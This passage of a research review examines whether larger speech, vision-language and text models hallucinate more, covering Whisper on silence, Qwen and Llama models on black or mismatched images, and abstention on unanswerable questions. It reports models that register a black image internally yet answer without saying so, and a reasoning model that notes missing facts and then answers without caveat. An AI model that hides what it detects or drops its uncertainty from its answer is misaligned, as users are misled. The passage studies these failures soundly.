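Turbo beats large-v3 by one clip on room tone and about two on music, but by more than a hundred on other non-speech sound, which is too many to be chance. Turbo also recovered almost as many spoken phrases as large-v3, and even that small gap may overstate large-v3's advantage, because Zolkepli had used large-v3 to screen the synthetic recordings. So the model with the shorter decoder is somewhat better at separating speech from non-speech sound other than room tone and music, as the language-prior account predicts.

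How much better Turbo does depends on what counts as output. It invents fewer sentences, but it is no better at returning an empty transcript. It left no non-speech clip blank, so its transcripts without words still contain a full stop or some other mark.

The same table gives a reason to be cautious about attributing the difference to size. Going from large-v2 to large-v3, which are the same size, lowered the rate on non-speech sound by 8.9 points. Removing most of the decoder to make turbo lowered it by 9.2 points, but OpenAI also trained turbo further after the removal, so some of that drop may come from the extra training.

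Turbo's four-layer decoder is also enough to produce the phrases that Whisper falls back on. Zolkepli collected 4,421 real recordings in which a separate speech detector found no voice, and all three OpenAI models wrote words on essentially all of them. The result for large-v3 is partly due to selection, because Zolkepli had used its failures to find many of the clips. Turbo's failures on the same clips are stronger evidence. Of turbo's outputs, 72.1% exactly matched an entry in a list of known Whisper hallucinations such as "thank you for watching", compared with 53.6% for large-v3. The shorter decoder apparently narrows the range of phrases without making turbo less likely to produce them.

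Turbo's shorter decoder also makes it less accurate on real speech. Zolkepli built clips in which a word or phrase repeats a known number of times and compared the repeats in the transcript with those in the audio. The 95th-percentile ratio was 1.00 for large-v3 and 18.3 for turbo, which means that in the worst 5% of cases turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the audio contained. Loops like these also account for much of the apparent effect of size in the tests on damaged speech.

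### Invented words in ordinary speech

Yan and colleagues varied the size of the language model more cleanly than any of the Whisper comparisons did, because they kept the speech encoder the same. With larger text models, the hallucination rate rose while the word error rate fell. The recordings are audiobooks, so the experiment doesn't directly test silence. It would still be the best evidence that a larger language model invents more, if it were clear what the hallucination rate measures.

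The hallucination rate can't be a share of reference words, although the printed formula defines it that way, and it can't be a share of all errors. A simpler version of the smallest model has a hallucination rate of 52.01%, but its insertions are only 3.69% of reference words. Its substitutions, deletions and insertions together come to 9.10%, so even if every insertion were a hallucination, hallucinations would make up at most 41% of errors.

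The paper's percentages for invented words could be shares of insertions, which would fit every row it reports. On that reading, the smallest full model inserts 0.74% extra words and 8.69% of those are inventions, or 6.4 invented words per 10,000. Yan and colleagues don't give insertion rates for the larger models. If insertions fell in proportion to the word error rate, the largest model would insert 0.53% extra words. Inventions would be 12.76% of those, or 6.7 per 10,000, so the apparent increase of almost half would almost disappear. If insertions fell below 0.50%, the largest model would invent fewer words than the smallest.

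If inventions made up a rising share of insertions as models grew, that would show only that ordinary slips, such as an extra "the", disappear faster with scale, not that inventions become more common. This weaker finding is plausible, and it agrees with what Radford and colleagues observed informally when they scaled up Whisper. Larger models made steadily fewer hearing errors, such as confusing similar words, while repetition loops and transcripts unrelated to the audio seemed "more stubborn". Yan and colleagues cite the Whisper paper as a precedent for inverse scaling, but it describes errors that decrease slowly with scale rather than increase.

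Direct counts suggest the opposite, at least for small models. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 recognizers, 14 of them versions of Whisper or smaller models distilled from it, on up to 1,000 clips from each of 13 collections, including medical consultations, court hearings and air traffic control. GPT-4o mini then compared each transcript with the reference to check for hallucinations. In one example, the speaker says "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper large-v3 writes "Thank you," which counts as a hallucination. Whisper small's "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" for "hungry action hippos fruit" counts only as a mishearing.

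The hallucination rate here is the share of clips with such an error. Averaged over the collections, it fell steeply from the smallest Whisper models to the mid-sized ones, then levelled off. That average includes versions with different training data, but the detailed results from Atwany and colleagues allow a stricter comparison between the tiny, medium and original large models, which share their data. From tiny to medium (39 million to 769 million parameters), the rate fell on all 13 collections. On recorded meetings, for example, it fell from 26.3% to 12.2%. From medium to large, which doubles the parameters, it fell on eight collections and rose on five. The large model did clearly better on a set of deliberately adversarial recordings (55.7% against 63.1%), but the other differences were at most 1.1 points, too small to separate the two models with samples of this size.

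Longer training may have raised the hallucination rate slightly more than extra size lowered it. Large-v2 has the same number of parameters as the original large model, but OpenAI trained it for 2.5 times as many passes over the data, with added measures against overfitting. Its hallucination rate is higher than the original's on 11 of the 13 collections, usually by a point or two.

These judgments are noisy. On a sample of badly wrong transcripts, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. Errors in the judgments would have to favor larger models very consistently to produce the drop from tiny to medium, but they could easily hide a small trend between medium and large.

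### Speech with pieces missing

Damaged speech is an intermediate case between these tests and true silence, because part of the recording is empty and the rest contains a sentence. Ginjala and colleagues blanked out up to 30% of the audio in one test and inserted a stretch of silence up to 75% of the original length in another.

In the blanking results, Whisper small inserted about five times as many words as large-v3, which is six times its size, mostly because small was much more likely to loop. Loops account for most of small's insertions but only 35% of large-v3's. Without them, about 7,300 insertions remain for small and 6,700 for large-v3.

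With Granite-Speech, whose two sizes share one encoder, the larger, 8-billion-parameter model inserted about a third more words. Loops don't explain the gap, because they make up between 49% and 57% of insertions in the two models, and anywhere in that range the larger model still inserted more words outside loops. This is probably the best evidence in the audio literature for a harmful effect of a bigger language model, but the larger model may instead be wordier in general. It also has a higher word error rate on clean read speech (2.42% against 1.53%), which Ginjala and colleagues attribute to wordy output. A model that adds words to intact sentences would be expected to add them to damaged ones too.

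Researchers also score blanked speech differently from silence. The reference transcript is still the full original sentence, so a model's guess from context counts as correct if it matches the missing word, and only wrong or extra guesses count as errors. The test therefore rewards a good language prior, which could only add errors on room tone.

Inserted silence is closer to an empty input, because there is nothing in the gap to guess. Its effect on large-v3 was erratic. With the longest silences, the insertion rate rose from 0.8% to 22.1% for speakers from England and from 1.0% to 3.6% for American speakers, but fell from 9.6% to 2.6% for Indian speakers. That drop casts doubt on large-v3's high insertion rate for intact Indian-accented speech, which earlier looked like evidence that scale does harm. Adding silence to the same recordings removed most of the problem, so a few runaway transcripts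 probably caused it. The wide confidence interval for large-v3's word error rate on this group, 9% to 44%, also suggests this.

Whisper small reacted differently again. Silence a quarter of the original length more than quadrupled its word error rate for African speakers, but longer silences left the gap between accents almost unchanged. Neither size was consistently better in these results.

Differences between designs are larger and more consistent. Qwen3-ASR, a recognizer from Alibaba built around a pretrained text model, has 1.7 billion parameters, close to large-v3's 1.55 billion. On the blanked recordings it inserted 1,353 words, about an eighth as many as large-v3, and loops made up only 3% of them. Inserted silence hardly affected its accuracy. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to its encoder, which passes the audio to the text model with little compression, whereas Granite's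 compresses it heavily. The models also learned from different data, so the encoder may not fully explain the difference. But Qwen3-ASR uses a full language model as its decoder, so a strong language prior evidently doesn't have to produce many invented words when part of the audio is missing.

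## Size comparisons on blank and mismatched images

A vision-language model answers questions about an image. If the image is black, the model can't leave its output empty as a speech recognizer can, so it should point out that the image is black. Two studies from 2026 tested how often Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models do this at different sizes, and their main results seem to contradict each other. In one, the larger model is more likely to notice that the image is black and answer anyway. In the other, fabrication on black images falls by half as the models get larger.

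### Three tests on a black image

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked each of nine open models 1,000 questions twice, once with the correct image and once with a black image of the same size. The questions cover object presence (350), position (250), outside knowledge (250) and counting (150). They then ran three tests on each model-question pair.

- *Does the black image register?* The test uses six fixed sentences, such as "The image is completely black." It measures how much the average log-probability per token of each sentence rises when the image turns black, and keeps the largest rise. A model passes if the rise is above 1.5, which makes a typical token about 4.5 times likelier.
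- *Does the output depend on the image?* The test compares the model's next-token probabilities with the real image (*p*) and the black one (*q*), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*). It is zero if the black image changes nothing. If "yes" drops from 95% to 20% and "no" takes up the rest, it is 1.34. The score averages the 30% of positions with the largest divergence, and a model passes above 1.
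- *Does the model commit to an answer?* A second language model reads the reply and judges whether it invents content or refuses.

The results sort each case into one of four classes.

| Class | Black image registers | Output depends on image | Reply | Share of 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Either | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Either | 18.6% |
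| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Answers | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

"Sycophancy" is a loose name, since no user pressures the model. The class contains cases where the model detected the black image, at least in the sense that sentences about blackness became more likely, and answered anyway. A probe on the model's activations also separates black images from real ones almost perfectly. The replies rarely show this. Of the 25 replies from this class that two annotators coded the same way, 20 were direct answers with no hint that anything was wrong with the image.

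The third test in earlier versions of the paper was faulty. It compared the probability of the model's own reply with that of a fixed refusal sentence, and counted the model as committed if its own reply scored higher. But a model almost always gives its own most likely reply a higher probability than a sentence somebody else wrote, even when that reply is a refusal. The test therefore mislabeled 4,299 refusals as visual sycophancy. It put the share of visual sycophancy at 72.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 95.3% for the 72B model and 98.9% for the newer Qwen3-VL-32B, although Qwen3-VL-32B invented answers for only 1.1% of the black images. Hong and Quan have since corrected the labels, without rerunning any model, and withdrawn the claim that increasing model size drives the rate of this failure toward 100%.

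### Moving between classes

The corrected results still show visual sycophancy rising with size in two families.

| Model | Visual sycophancy | Language shortcut | Robust refusal | All committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.5% | 27.5% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.1% | 4.7% | 55.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 34.3% | 21.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 48.0% | 34.7% | 16.9% | 76.4% |
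| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9% | 3.4% | 92.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation fabricate more often in both Qwen2.5-VL and Llama. The last column supports this only for Llama. In Qwen2.5-VL, the total rate of committed answers fell by 5.4 points, while visual sycophancy rose by 14.6 points.

Both can happen because the language-shortcut class also contains committed answers. Committed answers outside the visual-sycophancy class account for about 20 percentage points at 7B and only 0.3 at 72B. The small model often gave nearly the same answer with or without the picture. The large model's predictions shifted more when the image was black, so its fabrications passed the second test and were classed as visual sycophancy. The boundary between the two classes is also somewhat arbitrary. Raising the second threshold from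 0.5 to 2 lowers the overall share of visual sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%.

The larger Qwen2.5-VL model depends more on the image and fabricates slightly less. Its accuracy with the real image was also slightly higher, at 73.5% compared with 72.1% for the smaller model, so it did not fabricate less simply by refusing more often.

Llama is a real case of inverse scaling. The larger model gave committed answers more often, by about 31 points, in both the sycophancy and shortcut classes, while accuracy with the real image was nearly unchanged (69.9% to 71.0%). The black image also registered less strongly in the larger model, which averaged 2.53 on the first test against 3.24 for the smaller one.

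### The same family on other questions

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested Qwen2.5-VL at three sizes, before any retraining, on 1,000 questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, microscopy, scanned documents and video frames. Each question came in four versions, with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain or a wrong image from another domain. In one example, the 7B model received a black image and was asked how much a population grew between 1999 and 2013. It replied that the image showed 45 million people in 1999 and 60 million in 2013, and started to subtract.

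The table gives the share of replies judged to be mirages, which are answers that describe or rely on an image the model did not receive. The last two figures in the right-hand column are derived from the published averages over the three kinds of invalid image.

| Qwen2.5-VL | Black image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| 32B | 49.0% | 39.2% | 27.6% |
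| 72B | 36.5% | 30.2% | 17.6% |

Both studies find that the larger model fabricates less on black images. They seemed to conflict because one headline figure counts a single class of fabrication and the other counts all classes. The remaining question is why one study finds a drop of 5 points and the other a drop of 37.

Compression is one possible explanation. Hong and Quan compressed the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 4 bits each so that it would fit on one graphics processor, and they also compressed Llama-3.2-90B. The smaller models ran at 16 bits, so size and compression changed together. The other study spread the 72B model over three processors. It also tested 4-bit compression on a 7B model already retrained to decline, and fabrication on invalid images rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%. A model without that training may be more sensitive to compression, but the effect would have to be far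 larger to account for Llama's 31-point rise. Running the small models at 4 bits as well would be an easy way to settle the matter.

The choice of questions probably matters more. For the 7B model, the mirage rate over all invalid images ranged from 19.0% on scanned documents to 84.7% on microscopy, so a different mix of subjects could produce very different averages. Some of Hong and Quan's questions can also be answered without a picture, such as what the company Fidelity specializes in. A reply of "No, there are no skis in the image" is true of a black image but counts as a committed answer if it doesn't mention that the image is black. This rule doesn't seem to inflate the total by much, because the nine models gave committed answers to 43.8% of questions about whether an object is present, slightly less than for the other types.

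Prompt wording can affect fabrication more than model size does. An instruction to answer directly, which made the 7B model fabricate on nearly every black image, also raised its fabrication rate on same-domain wrong images from 37.2% to 85.2%. The largest gap between model sizes on those wrong images was 9 percentage points. The Qwen2.5-VL models averaged more than 50 tokens per reply, so Hong and Quan's prompt evidently did not force them to be brief. Llama-3.2-11B averaged 22 tokens, which left less room to mention that the image was black.

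The judges differ too. Hong and Quan used a compressed Llama model that was right on about 95% of 200 replies they checked by hand. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* used GPT-5.5, with a caption of the image that the tested model had actually received. Compared with human labels, GPT-5.5 caught nearly all mirages, but only about 60% of the replies it flagged were mirages, so the rates in the table are probably too high. With a simpler judge that reads only the reply, the average rate over all invalid images still fell as model size increased, from 74.9% to 67.9% to 61.6%.

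### Black, noisy and absent images

Hong and Quan also tested the models on random colored noise. Committed answers fell from 67.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 9.4% in the 72B model, a larger improvement than the modest one on black images. Visual sycophancy, the class that rose with size on black images, fell from 46.2% to 6.9% on noise.

Models rank differently on black images than on noisy ones. Mistral's Pixtral-12B committed to an answer on 91.0% of black images but 52.3% of noisy ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse on noisy images. But on the questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about equally often on black, white, gray and noisy images (between 72.6% and 74.6%). The differences between types of blank image may therefore depend partly on the questions asked.

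A model that refuses to answer questions about a black image may still answer when there is no image. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of one scene, also put its questions to models without attaching any images. Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused on 98% of Hong and Quan's black images, refused none of these questions. Google's Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 that asked for a count. The two tests also use different prompts and questions, so the missing image may not fully explain Qwen's different results. But a black image gives a model something to describe, and learning to describe it doesn't necessarily teach the model to check whether it received an image.

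For blank images, the evidence favors larger models within the Qwen families. Fabrication falls with size in Qwen2.5-VL on two sets of questions, on black images and on noise. It also falls with size in Qwen3-VL, where it starts low. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the larger model fabricates much more, but only two sizes were compared and the larger model was compressed. Changing generation had a bigger effect than size did in any of these families. Committed answers on black images dropped from 45.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 4.7% in the similarly sized Qwen3-VL-8B. Hong and Quan suspect that training after the initial phase explains the drop, but they can't separate its effect from the other changes between generations.

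LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an older open model, is further evidence that a model doesn't need to be large to refuse. It gave an answer for only 14.2% of the black images, well below Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate. Some of its refusals may reflect a general tendency to decline, because a LLaVA-NeXT model of the same size declined 15.2% of questions with valid images in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, more than any other model did before retraining.

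### Wrong images

A model can recognize a black image without reading the question, but to recognize a mismatched image it has to compare the image with the question. This comparison gets harder the more the mismatched image resembles the right one. In one example, the 7B model received a page of a financial statement and a question about the last month plotted on a chart's x-axis. The page had no chart, but the model answered "March 31, 2013".

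From 7B to 72B, the mirage rate fell by half on black images but only by about a fifth on wrong images from the same domain. The 32B model did no better than the 7B on either kind of wrong image. The same-domain improvement at 72B is larger than sampling error would produce with 1,000 questions.

A reply to a wrong image is not labeled a mirage if it describes what that image shows, even if the model never points out the mismatch. The lower mirage rates on wrong images therefore don't mean that models handle them better than black ones. The simpler judge, which doesn't make this exception, gave the 7B model a mirage rate of 79.2% on same-domain wrong images and 72.6% on black ones, in a smaller sample of 500 questions.

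Replies to wrong images are also harder to judge. The two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 replies to same-domain wrong images, compared with 13 of 140 replies to black images. GPT-5.5 sometimes misclassified an honest description of the wrong image as an answer to the question. If larger models give more such descriptions, the published rates understate their improvement.

Hong and Quan also tested unrelated images, chosen to contain none of the objects in the question. Qwen2.5-VL described absent objects as present in 15.1% of cases at 7B and 9.7% at 72B. In Qwen3-VL, the rate rose from 12.2% at 8B to 14.3% at 32B, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-VL-32B almost never answered when shown a black image, but with unrelated images it invented objects more often than the older and larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

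Comparing the two studies raises a similar doubt about Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, its average mirage rate over the three kinds of invalid image was 37.2%, not far below the 45.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If its rate on black images were about 5%, as Hong and Quan's results suggest, its rate on wrong images would have to average about 53%, against 31% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Either the newer model's low rate on black images carries over poorly to medical and document questions, or the model does much worse on wrong images than its predecessor.

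Results for larger models are more favorable on an earlier benchmark. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) took multiple-choice questions about images and made them unsolvable by removing the correct option, swapping in options from another question, or swapping in another image. A model scores only if it answers the original correctly and declines the unsolvable version, so a model that refuses every question scores zero. The table compares LLaVA-NeXT at 13 and 34 billion parameters.

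| What makes the question unsolvable | No hint | Extra option such as "None of the above" | Instruction to say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option removed | 18.3% → 53.2% | 18.2% → 29.9% | 38.8% → 55.2% |
| Options from another question | 31.4% → 56.7% | 29.8% → 22.6% | 57.8% → 61.9% |
| Wrong image | 29.8% → 53.4% | 37.9% → 50.6% | 54.2% → 72.5% |

The larger model is ahead in eight of the nine comparisons, including all three with wrong images. Part of the gain comes from answering more of the original questions, but that can't explain all of it. On the wrong-image set, accuracy on the original questions rose by about 10 points under a prompt designed to maximize it, while the combined score without a hint rose by 24 points. The comparison covers only two models, so a difference other than size may be responsible. Miyai and colleagues also paired questions with random images after removing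 general questions that would suit almost any picture, so most mismatches are easier to spot than a chest X-ray from the wrong patient.

These results suggest that larger models are somewhat better at catching images unrelated to the question. When the image is the right kind but still the wrong one, the only comparison by size shows no gain from 7B to 32B and a small gain at 72B. Such cases require looking carefully at the image, which extra parameters may not improve. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) collects questions with valid images that a smaller model answers correctly but a larger one from the same family gets wrong, such as choosing the missing piece of a picture or working out which way a camera moved.

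### False details and absent objects

A question can also be about the right image but describe it wrongly. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) asked models trap questions about photographs, such as one that mentions a black dog when the dog is light-colored. It recorded whether a model rejected the trap, recognized it but went along with it, or chose an "else" option outside the suggested answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL on photographs from one of the study's two image collections.

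| Qwen2.5-VL | Spotted the trap | Recognized it but complied | Chose "else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 2.5% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 7B | 14.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| 32B | 10.9% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| 72B | 18.1% | 54.0% | 40.3% |

If the first two columns both count as noticing, the 72B model noticed about 72% of the traps and the 7B model about 18%. But the share of traps that the model noticed and did not comply with was only 4 points higher for the 72B model. This resembles the pattern on black images, where the larger Qwen2.5-VL model's output depends more on the image, but the model still answers in 40% of cases. The study also allows for an explanation less favorable to the larger models, that the traps confuse them and their replies become inconsistent.

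The smallest model is also hard to compare with the others, because the scoring relies on exact keywords and the 3B model answered both parts of the prompt only about a fifth of the time. A model can also choose "else" and still defer to the misleading question. The older Qwen2-VL-72B chose "else" in 90.6% of cases, but the study classed 98.1% of its responses as deferring to the question.

Model size makes little difference when the question is whether an object is present. Hong and Quan tested models on 600 such questions from POPE, a standard test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image. Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.3% at 7B and 86.8% at 72B, and Qwen3-VL scored 88.5% at 8B and 87.0% at 32B. Most models score above 85% on this test, which leaves little room to detect an improvement.

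*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) is harder because it removes an essential part of an object from the image and has models answer whether that part is visible. None of the ten models tested got more than 75% right, and four got less than 50%, although they identified the parts correctly in the original images. The study varied reasoning effort instead of model size, and raising effort from none to the highest setting slightly lowered the score.

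In two other benchmarks, larger models declined more reliably, but both results come from Qwen's families. In *VirtueBench* (2026), which uses long videos, larger Qwen-VL models generally refused correctly more often, while several other families, such as InternVL and LLaVA-Video, rarely refused. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests questions a robot might face about its surroundings, found that larger Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, but the effect did not hold across architectures. Most of the evidence that scale helps with images therefore comes from a single developer's models, and the largest rise in fabrication was in a different developer's models.

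## Size comparisons on text questions without answers

Studies of text cover more model families than studies of images, so their results depend less on one developer's choices. But a missing answer is often harder to notice in text than in images, because a question without an answer can look just like one with an answer.

### Earlier work, from 2022 to 2024

Two older studies seem to disagree about whether larger models recognize their limits. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained four Anthropic models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, to predict which questions they would get right. They had each model answer every trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Each model was trained to give its predicted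 probability of a right answer through an extra output, separate from its text.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictor of whether it knows the answer scored 0.864, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This score is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a question the model knows than to one it doesn't. As the models grew, predictors trained only on trivia generally also got better on arithmetic, code and story completion, though the largest model's predictor reached only 0.606 on story completion. The predictors may have partly learned how hard a question is for any model, rather than what their particular model knows.

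In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They sorted the models' written replies into correct, wrong and avoidant. Models trained with more computation gave more correct answers and avoided fewer questions, but they didn't give fewer wrong answers. Among models without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), wrong answers became considerably more common as computation increased.

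Wrong answers therefore made up a growing share of the failures. Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a larger one gets 50 right, avoids 10 and gets 40 wrong. The larger model is more capable, but 80% of its failures are wrong answers, compared with 38% for the small one.

However, much of the early models' avoidance was a failure to produce an answer rather than caution. Zhou and colleagues counted an output as avoidance whenever they couldn't interpret it as an answer, even if the model had just continued an anagram with unrelated text. Some of the decline in avoidance with scale is therefore larger models learning to produce an answer at all. Instruction tuning also had a large effect, separate from size. In the study's nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models with and without it, the tuned models avoided far fewer questions and gave far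 more wrong answers.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A model could rank 100 questions perfectly by how likely it is to answer them correctly and still answer all 100. Kadavath and colleagues measured the ranking, using an output trained for that purpose, while Zhou and colleagues measured how often models declined to answer without such training. Zhou and colleagues also found that avoidance hardly rose as questions got harder, so any information the models had about their likely success had little influence on whether they declined.

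Kadavath and colleagues found a similar bias when they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". The new option was correct whenever the deleted one had been. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model picked the new option too rarely. Showing it 20 example questions didn't help.

Nearly all the questions in both studies have answers, so the results mainly concern partial knowledge. They don't show whether larger models are better at recognizing a question that nobody could answer.

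### Twenty datasets of unanswerable questions

The broadest test on text questions without answers is the 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and built three more by deleting information from maths and science questions. One question is what country will host the 2050 Olympics, which nobody knows yet. Another is when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. A third is what the University of Chicago holds every February, and it comes with a paragraph about the university's festivals that doesn't include the answer.

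The study tested 20 models, including several copies of the same model saved at different stages of training. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The definition was broad enough to include replies that corrected a false premise or gave an answer with enough caveats. The judge's labels matched human labels on 88% of a test sample.

The judge's instructions also included the dataset's label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label could be wrong. If the judge relied on that label, it would have credited models with abstentions they hadn't made, which would have made good and bad models' scores more similar. This matters because the main result on size is that models of different sizes scored alike.

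The table gives average recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, for Llama 3.1 after different kinds of training. Tülu 3 is an openly documented training recipe that researchers outside Meta applied to Meta's base models.

| Training after the initial phase | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Meta's instruction tuning | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
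| Tülu 3, worked examples | 0.43 | 0.57 | not tested |
| Tülu 3, then preference training | 0.53 | 0.67 | not tested |
| Tülu 3, then reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.66 | not tested |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that scale has almost no effect on abstention. This fits Meta's own instruction-tuned models well. The 405-billion-parameter model is fifty times the size of the 8-billion one, but its recall was only 2 points higher. The 70-billion model's recall was slightly below both.

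The models in the Tülu rows start from the same base models, but the larger one is 14 or 15 points ahead at every stage. So size made a substantial difference under this recipe, although it made none under the other.

Leakage could explain some of the Tülu gap. The recipe's training data include examples from CoCoNot, which also supplied questions for the benchmark, and the larger model may have learned more from them. But CoCoNot is only one of the benchmark's 20 datasets, so it probably doesn't account for all of a 14-point gap. Meta's tuning may also have taught the small model most of what it could learn about declining to answer, so that greater size added less. The 8-billion model's recall ranged from 0.43 to 0.66 depending on its training, a wider range than any size gap in the table.

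The models' precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so their recall did not come from declining every question. Size had little effect on precision in Meta's models.

### Which kinds of question improve

Kirichenko and colleagues report the effect of size only as an average over 20 datasets, which can hide improvements on some questions and declines on others. They also show how abstention varies with accuracy on answerable questions, which usually rises with size. More accurate models abstained more on grade-school maths problems with the facts removed, but less on questions about recent events whose answers had changed since training.

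This makes sense if the two kinds of question need different skills. Recognizing that a maths problem lacks a number takes some of the same reasoning as solving it. However, a model trained on a lot of information about a topic may answer a question about a recent event with something that used to be right. The comparison is across different model families, so it's only indirect evidence about size.

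Larger models also have more room to improve on some types of question than on others. Llama 3.1 8B already had a recall of 0.95 on questions with outdated answers and 0.79 on questions whose answer nobody knows, but only 0.53 on questions with a false premise. A larger model could therefore gain at most 5 percentage points on the outdated questions, compared with 47 on the false-premise questions.

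### Two maths problems with missing facts

Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable maths questions by taking problems that describe a situation before the question and deleting the description. One resulting question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 meters above the ground. The four answer choices, in meters per second, are 12√2, 6√2, 4√2 and 1/(2√2).

The ladder, wall and ground form a right triangle. If the ladder has length *L*, the top is at height *y* and the foot is at distance *x* from the wall, then *x*² + *y*² = *L*². If the foot slides away at speed *u*, the top slides down at speed *ux*/*y*. With *y* = 3, this gives

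speed of the top = *u* √(*L*² − 9) / 3

The question gives neither *L* nor *u*, so every option is correct for some version of the problem, even if the ladder's length is fixed. For a 9-meter ladder, the speed is 2√2 times *u*, so the first option is right if the foot moves at 6 meters per second, the second at 3, the third at 2, and the fourth at 1/8.

The reasoning model s1.1 writes several times in its reasoning that the length is missing, and raises the possibility that the user forgot to include it. It then tries lengths of 5 and 6 meters and works backwards from the options. It writes that 6√2 would require a very high speed, then gives 6√2 as its final answer without a caveat.

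Another problem lacks a single fact. Part of a man's journey is by train and the rest is by car. The trip takes 6.5 hours with 400 km on the train, and 7 hours with only 200 km. The model must find both speeds, but the problem doesn't give the total distance. With train speed *T*, car speed *C* and total distance *D*, the facts are

400/*T* + (*D* − 400)/*C* = 6.5

200/*T* + (*D* − 200)/*C* = 7

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, but subtracting one from the other removes *D* and leaves 1/*C* − 1/*T* = 1/400, so the car must be slower than the train. The final answer from s1.1 was 80 km/h for the train and 100 km/h for the car, which contradicts the given facts. If the two speeds are swapped, they fit a total distance of exactly 600 km. The model may have partly reproduced a textbook version of the problem, which would be a case of the language prior supplying the missing information.

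Deleting the whole description usually leaves a more obvious gap than deleting one number. One grade-school item became just "How many bolts in total does it take?" s1.1 treated this question as part of a nonexistent earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning training, abstained on 91% of the grade-school items. Its recall was lower on multiple-choice questions in maths (0.70) and graduate-level science (0.53). Answer options may make a gap harder to act on, since they give the model something to pick, but these subjects are also harder.

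### The loss from reasoning training

These failures are typical of s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained further on long chains of reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues compared s1.1 with the original model, and compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model.

| Model | Recall before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → s1.1 | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
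| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distilled | 0.66 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The average loss is 24 percentage points, or about a third of the models' abstentions, though the paper's summary gives it as "24%". Size can't be the cause, because the two models in each pair have the same number of parameters. Uncertainty often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, as with the ladder.

The test procedure may account for some of the loss. Once the reasoning ended or reached 4,000 tokens, the researchers inserted "Final Answer" before letting the model continue. That phrase prompts an answer more than a request for the missing length. The researchers did not insert it into the ordinary models' replies. A fairer comparison would end the reasoning with neutral wording.

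OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which the researchers could use only through the company's interface, had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. Raising its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. On the science questions, for example, recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. o1 and GPT-4o may differ in more than reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't show that such training is harmless, but it is a reason not to expect a loss of 24 points in every reasoning model.

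Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered recall much less in the Tülu models, by 2 points at 8 billion parameters and 1 point at 70 billion. At both sizes, most of the training effect came from earlier stages.

### Permission to decline

Instructions can also reveal a size difference that doesn't appear without them. In *DNR Bench*, Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen models trained on R1's reasoning. One set of 50 questions lacks the information needed for an answer, and another set of 25 refers to documents or other material that doesn't exist, a text version of the missing image. The models answered first without guidance, then with instructions that told them, among other things, to decline when a question has no answer. The table shows how often they correctly declined or pointed out the problem within 1,000 tokens.

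| Model size | Unanswerable, no instructions | Unanswerable, with instructions | Nonexistent source, no instructions | Nonexistent source, with instructions |
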